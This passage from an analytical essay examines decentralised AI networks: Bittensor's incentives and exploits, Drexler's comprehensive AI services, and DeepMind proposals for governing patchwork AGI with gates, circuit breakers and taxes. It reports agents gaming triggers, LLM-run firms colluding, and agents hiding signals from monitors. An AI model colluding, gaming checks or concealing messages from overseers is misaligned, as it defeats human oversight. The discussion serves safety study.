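Lui and Sun also compared pay with stake and with performance. Validators' pay followed their stake closely, with correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95. This is expected, because Bittensor pays validators who agree with one another exactly in proportion to their stake.

Miners' pay had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with their own stake, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with their performance. Lui and Sun take this as evidence that the network rewards miners more for holding tokens than for doing good work. But the formula for a miner's pay uses the validators' stake, not the miner's own. Also, miners who earn a lot and keep their tokens staked will end up with large stakes, so the pay may well be causing the stake.

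The other problem is the measure of performance, called "trust", which is the fraction of a miner's score that remains after clipping. In the example above, C's trust is 0.85 and E's is 0.90, although C earned more. Trust shows whether validators agree about a miner, so a terrible miner to which every validator gives a weight of 0.01 has a perfect trust of 1.

So these correlations don't show how well Bittensor pays for quality. To find out, someone would have to test the miners' work independently and compare the results with their pay.

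### Copied weights, fake miners and poor tests

Testing miners costs money, but a validator can avoid the expense by copying the weights that other validators publish. Because the algorithm rewards agreement, the copier may earn as much as the validators it copies. If validators holding most of the stake did this, the few still testing miners would decide everyone's pay.

Bonds are supposed to discourage copying. They build up slowly, so a validator that recognises a good miner early should earn more from it than one that follows later. But this doesn't work very well under the default settings. If Z discovers an excellent new miner and no other validator has rated it, a majority supports a weight of zero, so the chain clips Z's weight to zero and Z builds no bond. To reward Z's discovery, the subnet's owner has to reduce the penalty β, but then validators also lose less by showing favouritism.

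Subnets can also have validators encrypt their weights with a "timelock", which opens after a set delay, so copiers only get old scores. This helps if miners' quality changes quickly. But if the best translator this week is usually the best translator next week, old scores are nearly as good as new ones.

Fake identities are a separate problem, often called a Sybil attack. An owner gains nothing by splitting one validator into ten, because voting power depends on stake. But C's owner could register ten copies of C as separate miners and collect ten miners' pay, unless the validators noticed that the answers were suspiciously similar.

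Bittensor charges miners to register, and a subnet can hold part of that charge as a deposit. According to Bittensor's *Registration collateral*, miners recover the deposit gradually as they earn. Taostats' *Miner collateral* says the deposit is off unless a subnet switches it on. The deposit should deter people who register miners and never do any work. It would do little to prevent ten copies of C, since every copy that earned would get its deposit back.

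A poor test can also make a subnet reward the wrong thing, even with honest validators, no copying and no fake miners. Some work is easy to test. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* describes Synthdata, a subnet where miners predict the range of paths a price might take and validators later compare the predictions with what happened. There is no such check for a medical translation. If validators compare C's sentences with a reference translation, C's owner has a reason to train C to resemble the reference, including any mistakes in it.

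The protocol leaves this to the subnet's owner, who can improve the test, and to investors, who can sell the alpha of a subnet they think is useless. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators voted on how much each subnet received, an arrangement that Bittensor's *Dynamic TAO* calls an "apathetic oligarchic voting system". Tokenomist, a crypto data company, says that before the rules changed again in November 2025, subnet 28 increased its rewards by concentrating stake and aligning validators rather than through the quality of its AI.

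The market that replaced the vote could be exploited. From November 2025, subnets earned TAO according to how much money was flowing into them. TAO Daily's *TaoFlow Is Gone as Bittensor Ships Its Biggest Emission Mechanism Overhaul Yet* explains that someone who owned several subnets could buy into one, collect the extra emission, sell, and move on to the next. By the time they returned to the first subnet, their earlier sale there had little effect on the chain's moving average. Bittensor went back to using prices in June 2026.

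Prices are also an imperfect guide to usefulness, partly because emission itself affects them. Maymin, who co-owns a Bittensor project, shows that when members stake new TAO into a subnet's pool, the price rises by about 2Δτ/τ, where τ is the TAO already in the pool and Δτ is the amount added. Ten TAO raises the price by about 2% in a pool of 1,000, but by only 0.2% in a pool of 10,000. If this effect matters in practice, the tokens of small subnets should outperform those of large ones, and their advantage should halve when emission halves. Maymin found an average advantage of 1.17% a day before emission halved in December 2025 and 0.51% a day afterwards. This is close to the predicted halving, though he had only 13 months of data and the drop was only just statistically significant. The result suggests that a subnet's price partly reflects money the chain has already paid it.

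### What the network has produced

Bittensor has been much better at attracting money than at training large models. BTC-ECHO reports an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute, which found that the largest decentralised training runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than those behind frontier models. Templar, a Bittensor project that claims to be the largest active decentralised training network, had about 300 times less throughput than a frontier data centre. But decentralised runs were growing 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, which is a big assumption, decentralised runs would catch up in about five years.

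At a Bittensor conference in September 2026, a subnet team called Chutes announced a training run for a model with 8 billion parameters. The team put the cost at $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). That would be a very cheap run, but the release gives no test scores to show how the model compares with others of its size.

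Other subnets have had more success with work that doesn't require training a large model. BTC-ECHO cites a report in which the investment firm Grayscale ranks Chutes as the leading provider on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers pay to run AI models. Grayscale also says that Ridges, a subnet for coding agents, produced one that beat Anthropic's Claude 4 on a coding benchmark. Grayscale sells crypto investments, so it isn't a neutral judge, and Anthropic had released stronger models by the end of 2025. But paying customers on an outside marketplace are better evidence of usefulness than validators' scores.

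### What the rule selects for

A miner on Bittensor does best by producing whatever validators with a majority of the stake will score highly. A validator does best by having a large stake and agreeing with the other validators. An owner does best by keeping the price of the subnet's alpha high without withholding miners' pay. Together, these incentives select for work that scores well with large stakeholders, in subnets whose tokens investors want to hold.

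Such work can also be useful. Validators may run good tests, and investors may prefer subnets with real customers. But usefulness affects pay only through validators and investors. C would continue to earn if hospitals stopped using the translation subnet but investors kept buying its alpha. If investors lost interest, the subnet could fall below the gate and lose most of its TAO, even if hospitals had come to depend on it.

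The network as a whole may not pursue this rewarded goal very consistently. In July 2026, the 35 subnets were withholding all their miners' pay five weeks after the chain had begun to cut off subnets that did this. Their owners may have abandoned them or had other reasons. How far payments can steer a network like this is a more general problem.

The goal also depends on who can rewrite the rule. The formula for dividing TAO among subnets has had five versions since February 2025, counting a change in May 2026 that Taostats' *Tao Flow & Net Tao Flow* describes. Blockworks reports that only a group called the Triumvirate can upgrade the blockchain, and that the Rao Foundation runs the computers that approve new blocks. Steeves has published a plan to decentralise the protocol fully by about December 2027. Until then, ultimate control of Bittensor remains centralised, although its ownership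 is decentralised.

Some subnets may soon have an even simpler goal. Bittensor lists Null Consensus, an optional replacement for Yuma consensus, among its upcoming releases. It would pay validators in proportion to their stake and let the validator with the most stake determine what the miners earn.

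## The view that the network needs no overall goal

The designers of SingularityNET and Bittensor hope to get general intelligence from many separate programs, but it is hard to say what goals either network would have. Eric Drexler, who predicted with Miller in 1988 that a market of programs would have no goals, doesn't see this as a gap in the design. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that AI could learn to do any task people want done, far better than human experts, without any one system having goals for the world at large. He calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

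Drexler was arguing against a scenario common in AI safety at the time, in which an AI system becomes good at improving its own code, rewrites itself until it is far more intelligent than people, and then pursues whatever goal it happens to have. He thinks this scenario combines in one machine several things that engineers normally keep separate.

### Research, services, and services on demand

His argument begins with AI research. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research. These tasks are fairly separate. Inventing a training algorithm, writing a benchmark and designing a chip take different skills, and none of them requires an AI that can do everything. By 2017, researchers had used machine learning to find better network designs and training algorithms. As they automate more of the work, AI should improve faster, which gives them better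 tools for automating the rest. The self-rewriting AI was supposed to produce a feedback loop of this kind, but in Drexler's version the loop runs through a whole field of research, and no program has to modify itself.

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task performed for a client. One of his examples is translation, where a program takes in a text, returns a translation, and is finished. Knowing a lot of chemistry, history and psychology would help it translate, so a very good translation program might know more than any person does. But if its developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, it will spend its computing power only on the text it is given. Drexler draws here on the orthogonality thesis, which people usually cite as a warning. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent system could have a goal as limited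 as translating one page by noon.

This matters because of what AI theorists call convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. These are useful for almost any goal that extends indefinitely into the future, so a capable AI with such a goal might be dangerous. An agent translating a page has no use for them, and pursuing them would only slow its work.

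Drexler argues that a collection of services can learn to do new things, because general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities, and development is itself a service. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, he said that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence. Suppose the kidney charity in Lisbon wants to search forty years of handwritten patient notes, and no agent on the network can read them. One service would ask the charity what it needs. Others would propose designs, train a program to read the notes, test it on difficult handwriting, and monitor it after release. The program would then stay the same until somebody released a new version. The collection would have gained an ability without any of its services rewriting itself.

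The scheme relies on separating learning from competence. Drexler points out that we call a child intelligent for what she can learn and an expert intelligent for what she can do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new memories, she could still solve hard problems. AI developers routinely separate the two by training a model and then releasing a fixed copy.

CAIS is a heterogeneous network, but it could easily have a single owner. Drexler says that automated research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, and one of his arguments supports centralisation. A thousand self-driving cars that pool their records gather experience a thousand times as fast as one car, and they share the cost of training. The owner of agent C, the Porto translator, does not share its medical sentences, and its rivals presumably don't share theirs. A company that owned all the translators could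 pool these sentences, so it might build a better translator than competing companies would.

### Whether rational parts make a rational whole

Drexler calls the case for expecting a collection of services, each with a bounded task, to act like a single agent "extraordinarily weak". That case usually rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Even a program that acts only once, or never acts, satisfies the theorem's conditions, because it can't make inconsistent choices.

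The theorem also applies to each agent separately. There is no standard way to add up several agents' utility functions, and rational agents can end up with a result that is worse for all of them than some alternative. The four owners in Lisbon did this when they failed to buy a subscription that could have profited them all. Clients may even want the parts of a system to work against each other, as when one service proposes a plan and another looks for faults in it. A client who distrusts one agent can consult its competitor, which would be impossible if the two were a single agent.

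These arguments show that a network of rational agents doesn't have to behave like one agent, but not how often it will. On the predictive definition that Jørgensen and colleagues use, a group could count as a collective agent even if its members compete and deal with clients separately.

People may be the best evidence that general intelligence does not require a unified goal. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that evolved agents have no single utility function. An animal that ate poisonous berries would die, so animals have evolved a sense of taste that makes them spit out bitter ones. Heylighen follows Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology, in calling this a "vicarious selector", because it rejects a harmful action before natural selection eliminates the animal. Humans have many such selectors, including pain, fear, the immune system and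 social norms. Each responds to its own part of a situation, and nothing combines them into one score. An animal's hunger may outweigh its fear as it approaches food, until it hears a twig crack and runs. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency is useful because competing concerns limit each other.

He also argues that no intelligence could work by ranking every possible course of action against one goal. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. Outside chess, there is no limit to what might happen next. For example, an AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips might replace wooden parts with metal ones because of termites, and would then have to deal with rust. Intelligent agents need a way to ignore most possibilities, and Heylighen says their many separate values provide it.

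The evidence from evolution supports Drexler quite well, because people have general intelligence and don't seem to maximise any one thing. The argument from computation is weaker. Chess programs don't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either. They estimate which positions look promising and use these estimates to pursue a single goal, winning, at which they are much better than people. An agent that can't maximise its goal perfectly may still pursue it very effectively.

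Having many values doesn't make an agent harmless. Heylighen himself traces wars and coups to drives that humans evolved while competing for resources. He thinks AI lacks these drives because people select it for being useful to them. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, similarly argues that our intuitions about intelligence mislead us because every example we knew had evolved. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that the word "goal" is confusing because we use it for both an animal's permanent drives and a program's narrow targets.

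Heylighen's case depends partly on how people use chatbots. He observes that a language model is active only while it processes an input, and that its goals come from the user's prompt. But agents in a network can prompt one another, so the network could keep running for months after the last human prompt. Competition between agents might also select for something other than usefulness to people.

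### Goals that form along the way

Drexler and Heylighen still describe systems that mostly take their goals from somebody else. David Weinbaum, whose work persuaded Goertzel that goals were secondary, has a more radical view. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites a 2016 paper by Weinbaum and Veitas as a criticism of the rational-agent assumption behind most theories of AGI. The review itself uses a definition that relies on this assumption, in which an agent is more intelligent if it can achieve its goals in a greater variety of settings. This definition presupposes an agent that already has goals.

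In open-ended intelligence, the agent and its goals both form over time, and the goals are temporary. On this view, a system can show intelligence by forming a goal as well as by achieving one.

Suppose B starts keeping notes on every drug trial it reads, to save time. Hospitals offer to pay for the notes, so A begins to sell them, and D begins to check them for trials that contradict each other. After two years, the four agents mostly run a warning service for dangerous drugs, which none of their owners planned. Someone who measured the network's intelligence by how cheaply it summarised papers would overlook the warning service, its most impressive achievement.

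Drexler would presumably like this less, because in CAIS people decide which services they want, and a service that started to form its own goals would be faulty. In open-ended intelligence, forming new goals is how a system develops, and the same process that produced a drug-warning service could have led the four agents to sell patients' data. On both views a network can do without a fixed overall goal, but they differ greatly in how much control people would have over it.

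### Why tools might turn into agents

People in AI safety often call an AI that only does what someone asks a "tool", and contrast it with an agent that plans and acts for itself. Nick Bostrom, in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), and the writer Gwern, in 2016, doubted that tools would stay that way. As Everitt and colleagues summarise the worry, an AI becomes more helpful as people hand over more tasks to it, so there is a strong incentive to give specialised tools more general abilities. Safe tools may be possible in principle, but competing organisations might be unable to resist building agents.

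Suppose B has to wait for a person to approve each of the twelve steps in a job, and each approval takes an hour. A rival that acts on its own will finish twelve hours sooner. If the approvals rarely change anything, clients will soon stop paying for them.

Drexler replies that the incentives to build a general, self-modifying agent are surprisingly weak. People value AI for what it does for them, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. If AI services can develop any new service on request, they can do all of this without a self-modifying agent, which would be harder to build and riskier but no more useful. He accepts that speed is an advantage in markets and on battlefields, and that people will hand quick tactical decisions to AI. But he expects them to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because speed matters less there, the stakes are higher, and they have time to evaluate an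 AI's advice. He also expects many agents to be built as products with bounded tasks.

This is a good answer for clients. The charity wants an accurate summary, not an agent with plans of its own. But networks such as Bittensor pay the agents' owners, whose interests are different. B's owner wants as many jobs as possible, for ever, and an agent that keeps looking for new ways to earn money would serve that purpose better than one that finishes a job and stops. Drexler mentions "money-maximizers" as a particularly difficult problem, and he thinks somebody will probably build an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then advanced AI services will have made the world better able to defend itself.

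Everitt and colleagues also raise the possibility that a system of tools might acquire the properties of an agent even if every part is a specialised tool. The actor–critic method is a small-scale example, since neither part maximises the reward but the two together do. Something similar could happen in Lisbon. One service forecasts which medical topics will be popular, a second picks the most profitable jobs, a third does them, and a fourth records the earnings and reports them to the forecaster. Each task takes only minutes, but the cycle continues indefinitely, and the four services together would behave much like a firm that maximises its profit.

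Drexler largely concedes this point. He wrote in 2019 that there is no bright line between agents and non-agents, and that the conditions for avoiding unintended agent-like behaviour need more study. He expects services to interact in perverse ways routinely, but thinks developers would learn from these failures, which makes the danger very different from a sudden confrontation with one powerful agent.

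Drexler's more recent answer, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, is to organise AI systems as people organise large projects. Competing models would propose plans, other models would criticise them, and people would choose between the plans. Specialised systems would then carry out parts of the chosen plan with limited budgets and authority, while others monitored the results. He argues that no single component has to be trustworthy, and that collusion is difficult among components with opposing roles, different training and limited communication. In such a project, a monitor could detect and report the profit-seeking cycle in Lisbon, and a manager could stop the earnings data from reaching the forecaster.

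But a network without central control has no such manager. In Lisbon, D is the only monitor, and its job is to compare figures. Nobody can order A to stop using the forecaster. The charity could hire one of D's competitors to run checks, but that would protect only the charity's jobs. Drexler makes a strong case that an organisation could combine many AI services without creating an overall goal, but the case is weaker for a network in which nobody is responsible for noticing that a goal has emerged.

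### Services and agents in 2025 and 2026

Drexler's forecast has had mixed success. In 2019 he doubted that training a single, undifferentiated system to do a comprehensive range of very different tasks would offer a compelling advantage. Large language models come fairly close to that description, since the same model can translate, write software and discuss medicine. But developers release them as fixed copies, and people mostly use them one request at a time, much as he expected of services.

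Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, fits these general models into his scheme by saying that being a generalist is becoming a specialised role, in which a model directs more specialised agents. In his later overview, he writes that systems with many components have become dominant, and that products sold as "agentic" organise work on particular tasks rather than pursue goals of their own. This is his own reading of the industry, and it suits his theory. The overview is itself an example of what he describes, since Claude, Anthropic's model, picked out and summarised the main ideas from his earlier essays, and Drexler directed the revisions and edited the result.

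Companies also sell agents that can work for hours on a coding or research job with little supervision. These aren't necessarily counterexamples, because a long task can still be bounded. An agent that spends two days repairing a program and stops when it passes its tests is providing a service in Drexler's sense. An agent told to keep increasing the value of an investment account has an open-ended goal, even if each trade takes a second. The length of a task is therefore less informative than whether it has an end and a budget, and who decides what the agent does next. By that standard, most chatbots and coding agents probably count as bounded services, because a person assigns each job. A Bittensor miner is harder to classify, because each request it answers is bounded but it keeps earning until its owner stops it.

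Drexler's forecast is difficult to refute, because he counts agents with bounded tasks as services. It would be evidence against it if people chose open-ended agents even when bounded services could do the same work. So far, they may not have had much choice. Heylighen cites early evidence from Kirgis and colleagues (2026) that AI agents still do significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. He calls these results initial indications, and the technology is changing quickly. But if open-ended agents are rare mainly because they don't yet work well, their rarity doesn't count against Bostrom and Gwern, who predicted what people would build once they could.

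## The view that general intelligence may arise unplanned and should be governed as an economy

In Drexler's safest arrangement, a manager decides what each AI service may do, but Tomašev and colleagues worry about a network that never had a manager. They think patchwork AGI might emerge while businesses are just buying and selling useful agents, and that people might not notice straight away. They consider this plausible enough to prepare for, though they don't claim it is the most likely route to AGI, and they say most safety methods assume one powerful system from one developer. They propose treating the network as an economy and governing it with rules about identity, deposits, taxes and emergencies.

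### How a patchwork could assemble itself

The hypothesis starts from the observation that AI skills are uneven. A model may reason at PhD level on a hard problem but make a basic mistake on an easy one, and models with different training and tools have different weaknesses. If agents can find one another and hand over work, each can make up for what the others lack, even though nobody set out to build a general system.

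One piece of the evidence is now out of date. Tomašev and colleagues observed that most models were limited to software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) estimated that one model could handle tasks of 16 hours or more, about the most METR's tests can reliably measure. A model that can do longer tasks isn't necessarily good at more kinds of task, but single models are less limited than they were when the hypothesis first appeared.

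Agents with different owners also need a common way to communicate. If 50 agents each needed a custom link to every other, their owners would have to build 1,225 links. With a shared protocol, owners need to adapt each agent only once. Examples include the Agent2Agent protocol and the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 to connect AI systems to data and tools. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

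Tomašev and colleagues expect cheap specialists to survive even if the best general models become much cheaper, because a specialist could still undercut them slightly. But a slight saving may not be enough. If a general model translates a page for 0.010 tokens and agent C does it for 0.008, the customer saves 0.002 tokens but has to find C, agree terms and check the result. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that this extra work will determine how fast the network develops. The network will stay sparse if agents remain troublesome to use, but if standards remove most of the trouble, it could grow more complex faster than anyone can build safeguards.

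The change could be gradual, as the network accumulates skills, or sudden, if someone introduces a better orchestrator, a program that divides up tasks and assigns them to agents. Suppose that for a year the Lisbon network has had agents that read drug trials, run statistics, order chemicals and book laboratory time. Then a new orchestrator combines them into a working research programme in an afternoon. None of the agents has improved, so a developer who tested each one before release would have had no warning. The change could also happen without an orchestrator, since agents could buy the skills they lack from one another.

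People might supply some of the missing skills. An agent could pay a nurse to draw blood samples without telling her what the study is for. This could make the idea trivial, because a network that includes enough people can do whatever people can do. Tomašev and colleagues therefore count such a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and people only carry out narrow tasks.

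### How anyone would know

A developer can give a single model a set of tests, but there may be no clear moment when a network becomes generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member can solve alone, and whether they do so across enough kinds of thinking for the ability to count as general.

They don't give a procedure or say how much breadth is enough, but a test could try every agent alone on 400 tasks from 20 fields, and then try groups on the same tasks. Groups might reliably complete 120 tasks that every agent fails alone. If all 120 are programming tasks, the network is a good software team, but if there are six from each field, it looks much more general. The lone agents would need as much computing power as the groups, since ten agents might succeed just by making ten attempts. This is a concern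 because Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI* that today's groups of agents often gain efficiency from working in parallel, with little true specialisation.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose three things to monitor:

| What to monitor | A possible measurement | A complication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hardest tasks that the best groups can do | Repeat the test monthly and record how long the hardest completed tasks take human experts | Owners may not enter their best agents |
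| New abilities from new collaborations | Count how many first-time partnerships complete a kind of task that is new to the network | Someone has to decide what counts as a new kind |
| Stable "intelligence cores" | Use message records to find groups that communicate mostly among themselves for months, across many jobs | Agents can copy themselves, disappear or act through proxies |

If the share of first-time partnerships that produced something new rose from 2 in 1,000 in January to 40 in 1,000 in June, that would be worth investigating even if the network was still far from general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues recommend watching trends like this because there may never be a sharp threshold. But on an open network, there may be no one who holds all the message records. These trends also measure only what a network can do, so finding out whether it has a goal takes different tests.

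### When the members are themselves AGIs

Genewein and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, extend this idea. They use "AGI" for a system about as intelligent as a typical person, and ask how such systems might lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI). To count as ASI, a system would have to outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. One of the four routes they describe is a group agent made of many AGIs, such as a fully automated corporation.

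Such a corporation might not need an internal market. If a human manager can supervise ten people, a company with 10,000 workers needs four layers of managers, and information gets lost at each layer. An AGI chief executive might talk to every worker directly. The workers could also be copies of one model, with the same objective. The corporation could then be decentralised only in its computation, with one owner and one controller.

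Genewein and colleagues ask when markets will arise and when central direction will, without predicting which will win. They also ask whether a group of near-identical language models has any advantage over a single model besides speed. They describe how specialisation could reinforce itself. If specialists do a job with fewer resources, the group can use what it saves to add members and specialise further, which saves more. A network could therefore begin as a collection of agents with many unconnected owners and end up as a few very capable automated companies. Rules for a market of small traders might not suit those companies, which is presumably one reason that Tomašev and colleagues want measures against monopoly.

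### Four layers of defence

The proposal relies on defence in depth, meaning several safeguards that don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten. If they fail independently, one event in 10,000 gets past all four. But if the traders, the judges and the monitors all run on the same AI model, one trick might fool them all, and closer to one event in ten could get through.

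The first layer, market design, sets the rules of trade. The second sets a minimum standard for each agent, which must resist malicious prompts, run inside its own restricted environment, and stop when an authorised overseer orders it to. Stopping is harder in a network because if an overseer halts B, someone also has to find and halt the translation that B ordered from C.

The third layer is monitoring. Trained people and automated systems watch for danger, red teams attack the network to find its weaknesses, and investigators use the network's records to reconstruct failures. The fourth is outside regulation, including liability, insurance and international agreements. Company law can hold a firm responsible without finding one guilty employee, and Tomašev and colleagues think similar rules could cover groups of agents. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them.

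The DeepMind researchers argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because its agents' dealings are visible from outside, whereas a single system's reasoning is opaque. This is only partly true, because agents can hide signals to one another in prices, timing or product descriptions, as Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Institutional AI*, a reply to the DeepMind proposal.

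### Gates and circuit breakers

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where AI agents trade. People can design such an economy deliberately, or it can grow unplanned. The more permeable it is, the more events inside and outside it affect each other. They think current trends lead to a very permeable economy that nobody designed. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers have blamed on automated trading. In a permeable economy, a crash among AI agents could spread to ordinary businesses.

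In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to insulate the agents from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and a person would check their payments, code and messages before they took effect. *Virtual Agent Economies* also considers giving agents their own currency as a partial buffer.

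A completely sealed economy would be useless, as both papers recognise, because the charity needs to receive its summary. Any channel that lets useful work out might also let out something harmful. Human checks are also slow. Checking a million outputs a day, at one minute each, would take about 2,080 people working eight-hour days. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the checkers. They suggest first trying several designs on narrow, controllable uses to find out which gates work. That makes sense for a new market but does little about agents that already trade in the open.

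Circuit breakers would limit the damage when something went wrong. If the number of transactions jumped, or one group suddenly accumulated computing power, the system could automatically raise fees or impose speed limits for the agents involved. In the worst case, it would pause all non-essential activity until overseers understood the problem.

The trigger is hard to set well. In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated markets of scripted agents and estimated the probability that each transaction was harmful. In a market of seven agents, a breaker that froze any agent whose average reached 0.35 kept the overall average at 0.30. A stricter trigger of 0.20 cut the agents' total earnings by about two-thirds, yet the overall average rose to 0.33. A looser trigger of 0.50 raised earnings by a third, and the overall average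 was again 0.33. In another market, some agents deliberately stayed just below the trigger, and the average probability of harm rose to 0.35.

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to do this, and recommend that monitors keep the triggers secret and change them. But honest owners can't easily follow secret rules, and outsiders can't easily tell whether an overseer applies them fairly. Pierucci and colleagues prefer explicit rules, because they want agents to see that complying is in their interest.

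### Making agents pay for harm

A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they cause others. Tomašev and colleagues propose one for a shared database that agents search for information. An agent that fills the database with near-duplicates makes every later search slower and less accurate, but very little of that harm falls on the agent itself. The fee for adding a passage would rise with its similarity to the verified passages already there.

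Suppose each fully redundant passage adds a millionth of a token to the cost of a search. If the database handles 1,000 searches a day and keeps the passage for 100 days, the passage adds 0.1 tokens in total. The fee for uploading a passage could be 0.1 tokens multiplied by its similarity to existing passages. After a job for the charity, B has 40 passages it could upload. It would pay 0.095 tokens for each of the 30 that are 95% redundant and 0.01 tokens for each of the ten that are 10% redundant. B makes 2 tokens on the job, and sorting out the duplicates would cost it 0.5 tokens.

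| What B does | B's profit without the fee | B's profit with the fee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uploads all 40 passages | 2.00 | −0.95 |
| Removes the duplicates and uploads 10 | 1.50 | 1.40 |

Without the fee, B saves half a token by uploading everything, but this costs the other users nearly three tokens. The fee makes B better off removing the duplicates.

The fee depends on similarity being a good measure of harm. If a second agent independently checks a dose and gets the same answer, its entry is valuable even though it is redundant. A similarity measure would also treat an invented dose as original. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes desirable, and say that each kind of problem would need its own way to estimate the value of information. They would also charge low fees only for new information that someone can verify, which again requires a judge.

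Aiersilan and Savitt tested a more general tax on harm. When the two agents in each transaction each paid for all the expected harm, so that the same harm was taxed twice, total earnings fell from 262 to −68 and the harm didn't fall. When each paid half, earnings stayed positive, at 97. The tax is meant to make agents behave better, but these agents were scripted and couldn't respond to it. In a companion simulation that combined the tax with an adjustable standard for accepting work, harm fell by 34%.

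Tomašev and colleagues would also make B post a stake before a high-consequence task, and B would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that B had been malicious or negligent. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion to the paper by Pierucci and colleagues, give a condition under which penalties deter collusion, and it applies here too:

*pS* ≥ Δπ

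Here *p* is the probability that misconduct leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the gain from misconduct. If B saves 3 tokens by leaving out the side effects and the overseer catches one case in 20, B must stand to lose at least 60 tokens, three times what the charity pays for the whole job. A large company could afford such a deposit more easily than a university spin-off.

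Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested penalties on language models. Two firms, each run by a model, repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and prices fell as output rose. The firms often divided the market so that each dominated one product. The collusion was severe in half of the 90 runs without rules. Telling the models in writing not to collude did not reliably help. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs when a monitor checked the public market figures and a program issued warnings, fines and suspensions under published rules.

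This is good evidence that enforcement works better than instructions. However, the experiment measured collusion by much the same signs that the monitor looked for, so the firms might have learned to avoid those signs in particular. The firms also had no other market to move to.

### Safer agents and cheaper rivals

Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent may cost more than a careless one. If customers can't tell them apart, they will choose the cheaper agent, and the careful one will lose business. Tomašev and colleagues call this a critical risk. They propose safety certificates for which customers would pay extra, but admit that the risks of a complex task can be hard to estimate in advance. Even an accurate certificate might not help if the danger is to someone other than the customer. The charity has a reason to pay for a more accurate summary, but not to protect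 strangers from a market crash.

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) claims to reverse this disadvantage by building safety into the whole system. His design separates the powers to set rules, carry out tasks and judge results, as many constitutions do. Smart contracts would set the limits of a task, agents would work inside protected hardware that can prove which program ran, and independent verifiers would check the output before anyone could use it. Disputes would go to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation that runs through blockchain contracts.

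If every competitor had to use this system, a careless agent couldn't save money by skipping the checks. But the checks would still cost money, and customers could look for a cheaper agent elsewhere. Ruan illustrates the design with an imagined international payment and reports no trial with competing agents. He also has an interest in its success, since he works for the NetX Foundation, which is planning an economy that runs on its own token.

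### Who would judge, and who would enforce

A judge that is independent of the worker can still be unreliable. In Lisbon, D is independent of B but still passes summaries that leave out the side effects. Tomašev and colleagues propose that independent bodies supply the AI judges and that the judges pass strict performance tests. Someone would then need to know the right answers to those tests. Medical experts could check a random one in every hundred summaries against the original papers and compare their verdicts with D's. This would cost much less than checking every summary, but the experts would have to look for omissions as well as wrong figures.

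Someone must also enforce the rules. Tomašev and colleagues want a central directory that links every agent to a verified legal owner, and overseers who can expel agents or halt trading. They accept that this requires some centralised infrastructure. A network that adopted the full proposal would still have many owners, but control of it would no longer be decentralised.

If powerful people or the patchwork AGI took over the enforcement system, they could switch off the safeguards or use them as weapons. Tomašev and colleagues say that the governors must remain accountable and incorruptible, but do not settle how to ensure this.

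It is also unclear how to impose the rules on a network that is already open. Governments could act against owners they can identify, and could license private auditors and insurers to help enforce the rules. Tomašev and colleagues want countries to agree on common standards so that dangerous agents have no safe haven. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes the permeability of an agent economy as the result of many people's choices, which no single party controls. Owners might all be safer if they all accepted the gates, deposits and taxes, but each could earn more by staying outside and selling the same summary for less.

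## The view that competition would choose the network's goal

Owners who stay outside the rules would have more money to expand, and their rivals might then copy them. Some researchers think this competition could give a network a goal even if nobody designed one. Agents that bring in more money get more copies and more computing power. After enough rounds of this, most of the network consists of agents that are good at growing, whatever their first owners built them to do. The network's behaviour may then be easier to predict from the goal "acquire resources and spread" than from any purpose its founders stated.

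### Hendrycks and the conditions for selection

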